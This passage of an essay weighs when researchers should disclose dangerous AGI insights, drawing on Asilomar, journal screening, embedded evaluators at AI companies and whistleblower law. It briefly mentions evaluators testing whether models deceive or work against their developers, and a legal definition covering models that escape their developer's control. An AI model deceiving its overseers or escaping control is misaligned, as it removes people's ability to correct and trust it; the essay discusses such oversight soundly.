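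Davis also suggests that a forum's scoring system could act as a vote. Anyone may post, and readers downvote whatever most of them think harmful. This may work for posts that do damage slowly, but not for a training method that a competitor could copy within minutes. It also depends on most readers recognising the danger. If only a few experts do, they have to explain it to the others, and their explanation draws attention to the post.

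### The pause in DNA research

Biologists followed a deference norm in 1974. They had learned to join DNA from different species, called recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Because the bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, they feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cause cancer.

Paul Berg, a pioneer of the technique, had already changed his plans because one colleague objected. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Robert Pollack worried about what would happen if DNA from a tumour virus got into *E. coli*. Berg hadn't intended to put it there, but he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he held off.

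In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists worldwide to join them in postponing two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. One type could give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They asked only for careful thought about a broader group of experiments with animal DNA. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer.

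Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that all of them observed the pause. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, that the research should continue under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976. The NIH funded the vast majority of this research, so it could cut off funding to anyone who ignored the guidelines.

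This is good evidence that experts can stop for a while without a law, even when many of them disagree, but weaker evidence that stopping was necessary. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without incident, and that the colleagues who had seen no risk turned out to be right. The pause delayed some useful research, but it gave scientists time to agree on rules and won the public's trust.

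Berg's explanation of why Asilomar worked is discouraging for AGI. The people who raised the alarm were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments. They acted before opponents had organised, and the participants wanted to write the rules themselves so that nobody else would. He thought the same approach would fail on issues "beset with economic self-interest" or deep conflicts of values, and AGI involves both. AI companies also pay for their own research, so no single funder could discipline them as the NIH could discipline the scientists it funded.

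Another difference is that Berg and his colleagues could use a famous journal to describe the experiments they asked people not to do, because the danger lay in doing them, and any harm would probably have been accidental. With an AGI insight, the danger lies partly in the description. Researchers who published a list of the most promising methods they had agreed not to try would give everyone else a guide to what works.

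### Journals that screen papers

In the early 2000s, some people thought two studies could help make biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to look out for dangerous papers and seek outside advice. Under the principles set out in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, an editor should consider changing or refusing a paper whose potential harm outweighs its benefit. Bostrom and colleagues thought the agreement might have helped lift the curse, though it had no legal force.

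Few journals seem to have a written policy on research that could be misused. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life science journals, in which only 12 of the 155 that replied (7.7%) had one. One editor apparently thought such a policy meant using two methods of peer review. Most journals may rarely need a policy, since only 5.8% had reviewed a paper on research that could be misused in the previous five years.

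When editors do review these papers, they nearly always publish them. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the most controversial cases, including the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus and the synthesis of horsepox, and reviewers eventually favoured publication in all of them. One reason is that US policy since 1985 has allowed only open publication or classification for basic research. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors can't normally insist on removing the dangerous details, and classifying work done in an ordinary laboratory is impractical. The editors may also have been right that the benefits outweighed the risks, but this is hard to check. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that little information has emerged about how anyone carries out such assessments.

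Even a strict editor can stop only her own journal from printing a paper. If the author can try four journals, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, there is a 50% chance that at least one will accept it. The author may also be able to post the paper online without a journal. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which only 68% of the websites that host unreviewed papers did any screening before posting them. AI researchers usually post papers on such sites before any editor has seen them, so journal screening would come too late for most AGI insights.

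### A network of trusted researchers

Nate Soares of MIRI has suggested sharing dangerous insights only within a trusted group. He was writing about interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI model. He supports this research, but thinks that understanding models better may also help people make them more capable. He would like a network of researchers from different organisations who share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance the most capable AI.

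Soares admitted that keeping research closed has drawbacks. He guessed that the field wasn't yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI, and said that people who want secrecy should first worry about open work aimed solely at making AI more capable. He was concerned that interpretability researchers would probably find such insights before they had learned enough to make AI safe.

A network like this makes deliberation and voting possible, since members know who the others are and can discuss the details. Szilard's 1939 plan for laboratories to exchange manuscripts privately was similar. But each new member is another person who might leak. If every member has a 1% chance of leaking a particular idea, the chance that it gets out is 10% with ten members and 39% with 50. Their votes would also be less reliable than those of independent people, because everyone who joins has already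 agreed that AI is dangerous. And like Ruthenis's rule, the network can't restrain outsiders who find the same idea.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators see much more of their internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. This separates two decisions that an insider would otherwise make together: whether to warn the public and whether to give competitors the details.

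Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such terms can mean in practice. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the aim as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the removed material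 was hard to describe without revealing it.

The warning still reached people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's estimate that AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and writes that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR thus in effect made a proximity claim about a company's secret work, while the details that could have served as a direction claim stayed inside the company. Competitors did learn that automated research was producing results, but Anthropic's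 chief executive had already announced that.

Readers have to trust METR, though. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have read the evidence differently. Cotra (2026) had objected in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Her objection is strongest for evidence that competitors couldn't use. A company also has commercial reasons to claim that as much of its evidence as possible would help its rivals, and outsiders can't check whether a particular redaction was necessary.

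On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four groups, which it can ask to remove confidential information and to delay publication. One of the four is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, which gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one.

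That restriction matters a great deal for AGI, because the internal models are likely to be the strongest. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to it, so a few people with authority over the company will see everything. The public will learn what Transluce asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected the conclusions.

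Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement.

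A company that can remove evidence but can't hide the removal has a weaker veto than the colleagues in the ten-person example, because readers will notice if it objects too often. But a visible gap can itself draw attention, as the missing fission papers did, so an evaluator has to describe what is missing without hinting at the method.

Neither company is bound by an accepted standard. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and OpenAI told NPR much the same. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers thought the November agreements fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)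 that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages.

The engineer who has evidence that AGI is a year away might do best to tell an evaluator in the same building, who could check her claim and warn the public without revealing how the system works. But OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer who isn't on the list therefore can't give Apollo her evidence without her employer finding out.

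## Whether lone disclosers do more good than harm

Any rule of deference will sometimes require someone with important evidence to keep quiet because her colleagues disagree. Critics think such silence has usually been a mistake, and "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" concedes much of their argument.

### Ellsberg and the historical record

Bostrom and colleagues ask what would have happened if everyone had always followed the principle, and find it far from clear that the world would be better off. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often while existing institutions were trying to suppress it. In the 2013 version of the paper, they noted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun, an example the 2016 version omits.

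"The Unilateralist's Curse" discusses Daniel Ellsberg, the American military analyst who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was. Most people cleared to read them presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues offer three replies to this objection.

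One reply is that people may remember lone action mainly when it turned out well, perhaps because the successes were rarer than the failures but more extreme. That would make the record of lone action look better than it is, but lone action could still have done more good than harm. If nine disclosures out of ten each do one unit of harm and the tenth does 20 units of good, the net result is 11 units of good. The reply works only if the forgotten failures did more harm than the remembered successes did good, and Bostrom and colleagues don't try to add them up.

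They also suggest including people outside the government in the imagined vote. Many Americans might have voted for publication, so this vote could have supported Ellsberg. Including them seems reasonable for the Pentagon Papers, since the public was paying for the war and fighting in it. But a person who chooses the voters after making up her mind can usually find some who agree with her. An engineer who wants to warn people about AGI can imagine a vote of the public, while a manager who disagrees can imagine a vote of the staff. Including the public also strengthens the case for disclosing warnings more than the case for disclosing methods, because the public has an obvious interest in learning that a company thinks its own system is dangerous, but much less in learning how the company trained it.

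The last reply is that the curse may have done good by offsetting an older bias toward deference. If scholars used to defer far too much, the curse would have brought the amount of lone action closer to the right level. Bostrom and colleagues think this bias was probably strong before the Enlightenment, when few people dared to contradict the Church, and that it has since weakened. Scientists now win prizes for being original and for being first, so there may be little deference left to offset the curse, and it may do more harm in science than ever before.

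This last reply is the most convincing, but it greatly limits the principle. People should defer more only where the curse is stronger than the pressures that already keep them quiet. Someone would have to find out how strong those pressures are among the people who know most about AGI.

### How much pressure there already is

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the pressure against acting alone is strong almost everywhere and always will be. People like to agree with those around them and are loyal to their friends. Dissenters have been executed, sued and passed over for promotion. Most important, according to the essay, it is very hard to think of a better way of doing things, and a general principle of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress. The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but argues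 that people already understand the dangers there and that well-meaning individuals cause little of the trouble. It says that anyone who argues for silence should point to a specific harm.

Its heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor whose colleagues rejected his advice to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov is a poor example for an argument about speaking up, because he did good by refusing to pass on a warning.

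In the threshold model, ten careful people do best if each publishes only when her estimate is above about 1.5. If fear of losing their jobs already holds each of them back by that much, they are at the best threshold without having heard of the curse. If they then read about it and each adds another 1.5 to be safe, a disclosure worth +1 stays secret 79% of the time instead of 2.5%. The average benefit per idea falls from 0.34 to 0.15, barely above the 0.14 they would get with no caution.

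Some AI employees have a lot to lose by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the choice that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write "AI 2027", faced in 2024. He could keep nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity he had already earned, or keep his right to criticise the company. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

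In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks came from activity that was still legal. The signers asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, allow public criticism, and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who revealed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

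The signers accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They mostly wanted the freedom to say that a system was dangerous.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might still hesitate to disclose. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. Mikita Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups, and denied sharing any intellectual property. Jasmine Wang said she was told she was fired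 for opening an executive's email, which she had once needed access to for work.

OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Both sides have an interest in their own version, and outsiders can't yet tell which is right. But even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings, employees who don't know which conversations led to them may well avoid all such conversations.

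The pressure to stay silent falls hardest on insiders with specific evidence of danger, who can give the most useful warnings. Other talk about AGI attracts much less pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter about pacing AI, and executives and academics often gain by talking about AGI. There are probably too few disclosures from insiders with such evidence, and there may be too many of other kinds, so a general rule to speak less often would fit the situation badly.

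### What the law protects in 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California has protected some AI employees who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) explains that companies may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but she needn't be right.

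The California Labor Code defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An engineer's evidence that an unreleased model can escape its developer's control might therefore meet this definition. Evidence only that AGI is a year away probably wouldn't, because speeding up a race to build AGI isn't on the list.

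She may not qualify anyway. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that a court may have to decide who they are. Other employees are protected only when they report violations of the law, although these include false statements by their company about catastrophic risks. Contractors get no protection, even though AI companies often hire them to test safety. A California Assembly analysis records that lawmakers removed contractors from the bill.

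To be protected, an employee must also make her disclosure to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over her or the power to investigate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and report what comes through it to their boards every quarter. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue of over $500 million, but an employee who sues for damages could cost it much more.

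European law protects more people. In their guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch explain that from 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblowing Directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and the employer has to prove that any punishment had nothing to do with the report. A whistleblower can go to the company or straight to a public authority. She can go to the press if they fail to act, normally within three months, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger, such as from irreversible damage. She can reveal trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest.

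The EU's AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool and promises to tell whistleblowers within 14 working days whether it can handle their case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But the Directive covers only breaches of the law, and building AGI quickly isn't one. Koivula and Koch also found it unclear whether the Directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, which may be the most advanced ones.

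The United States still had no equivalent federal law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. They support a Senate bill that would protect employees who disclose any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 victims. Senators had also proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

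These laws steer insiders towards officials, which creates something like a deference norm. Suppose ten insiders have the same harmful information, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly wanting to release it. If they all take it to one official, who judges independently with the same error rate, and accept the official's decision, the chance of release falls from 82% to 13%. The official would also wrongly block 16% of the disclosures worth +1. The European exception for going public gives insiders a remedy when officials do nothing. It also lets the most determined insider decide, but usually only after someone else has had a chance to review the evidence.

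### When people have other motives

A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that the curse depends on everyone wanting the common good, which wasn't true in the most famous cases. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed, and the Church didn't share Galileo's aims. Ellsberg would therefore have been wrong to treat his colleagues' silence as an impartial judgment against disclosure.

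The same applies to silence inside an AI company. In the earlier model, ten researchers had signals that were 75% accurate. When nine of them, all impartial, acted on their signals and stayed silent, the odds against publication were 6,561 to 1, even after counting the tenth researcher's favourable signal. Suppose instead that each of the nine would stay silent because of contracts and fear 90% of the time if disclosure would be good, and 95% of the time if it would be bad. Their silence then multiplies the odds against disclosure by only about 1.6. The tenth researcher's favourable signal outweighs that, so she can be about 65% confident that she should speak.

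However, mixed motives don't remove the basic problem that one person can decide for everyone. When people are selfish, that person may be the one with the most to gain rather than the one with the best evidence.

Mixed motives undermine the principle of conformity, the proposed remedy for the unilateralist's curse, because it is addressed to people who are "acting out of concern for the common good". If only they follow it, the public will hear less about AGI from people who have nothing to sell, and just as much from companies that want investment. A voluntary norm against saying that AGI is near could therefore make public discussion worse.

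Commercial motives often discourage the disclosure of research methods, because companies usually lose by telling rivals how they are building AGI. Academics and independent researchers have the strongest selfish reason to publish a promising method, because they want the credit. Some of them also care a great deal about the common good, so an appeal to their conscience might have some effect. Companies probably need laws with penalties, such as California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

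### Where institutions catch mistakes

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument about the curse but doubts that it matters in most of life. He notes that most cities could probably afford to cool the earth by releasing sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but thinks it very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Governments deal with such questions through long and tedious negotiations, in which they also share what they know.

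In Armstrong's main example, a researcher uses a computer to search for malaria drugs, and the program warns that a promising molecule may have side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on anyway, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch such dangers. Markets likewise encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most people are usually right about them. Individuals can make these mistakes safely because somebody else will notice them.

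Armstrong makes exceptions for tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies. A tail risk is a small chance of extreme harm. Such disasters are so rare that society has little practice in preventing them. People also have to rely on theories instead of data, so their estimates vary widely, which makes the curse worse. In the bell-curve model, doubling everyone's typical error raises the chance that at least one of ten people releases an idea with V* = −1 from 82% to 98%. His example of an under-regulated area is petrol in the 1920s, when governments had no effective way to stop companies from adding lead to it. With new technologies, a large company may spread a popular but harmful product so widely that regulators can't get rid of it.

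He named future AI, not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. Governments have since passed laws on AI, and the EU began enforcing its AI Act in August 2026. But these laws mostly govern what companies build and what they must report, and place few limits on what a researcher may publish about a method.

A claim that AGI is near goes through something like the drug trials, since other forecasters can criticise it, journalists can ask for evidence, and listeners can change their minds. Developers also test a claim that a method is promising when they try the method, but those tests only weed out methods that don't work, so one that works dangerously well would pass. Armstrong's exception therefore fits direction claims much better than proximity claims.

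Survivorship bias weakens the argument from history, because if a past disclosure had ended humanity, nobody would be here to count it. One commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that the machine gun's inventor only hastened something others would soon have invented, whereas a new invention might decide humanity's whole future. Another replied that every age could have made the same claim about itself. That is a good reason to require specific evidence of danger, which the essay calls for, but it doesn't show that the claim will always be false.

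### Independent thought and honest reporting

Withholding true information can also damage the habits a field relies on to correct its mistakes. Bostrom defines a norm hazard as the risk that information will disrupt the shared expectations that a good social norm depends on. In a society with little corruption, honest people do well because they can expect others to be honest. If they learn that everyone else is taking bribes, honesty starts to look foolish. Bostrom adds that even small adjustments to a norm might weaken it.

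Suppose that 20% of new AI models have some dangerous ability, and that researchers always report it when they find it. Readers can then assume that a tested model with no report is safe. If researchers begin to withhold half of these reports for fear of encouraging a race, 11% of the tested models with no report will be dangerous. Readers who learn of this will also have less confidence in the researchers who still report everything. Strictly, the norm hazard is the news that others are withholding results, because each researcher who hears it has less reason to keep reporting her own.

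Leaks can damage useful norms too. Companies let evaluators see secret work because they expect the evaluators to keep it confidential. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. If employees or evaluators often disclosed more than they had agreed to, companies would have a better excuse to end such relationships.

A comment on the LessWrong essay proposes that people "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" to keep the benefits of dissent without the dangers of acting alone. People should form their own views and argue for them, but base important actions on many people's views. The comment adds that agreement is worth most when it comes from people who usually disagree. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds that AGI will arrive within two years, and each ends up at 70%. If their evidence is independent, together it justifies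 about 93%, but if all three simply copied the same expert, the answer is still 70%.

Bostrom notes that thick fog would have helped the drivers who followed each other to the music festival, because nobody could have seen the car in front. Each driver would have relied on her own memory, and about two-thirds would have arrived. Pressure to agree could have the opposite effect on AI researchers by making them copy each other's mistakes.

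A researcher can't debate a secret method with the whole field without revealing it. But she can still say honestly how dangerous she thinks AI is and admit that she is withholding some of her reasons. Admitting this might draw rivals' attention, especially if she works at a leading company, but it damages trust less than a false denial would, and it lets readers know that her published work is incomplete. Forecasters who use only public evidence hardly face this problem. They can publish their estimates and reasoning, even when most of their colleagues disagree, and leave decisions about slowing AI development to governments and companies acting together.
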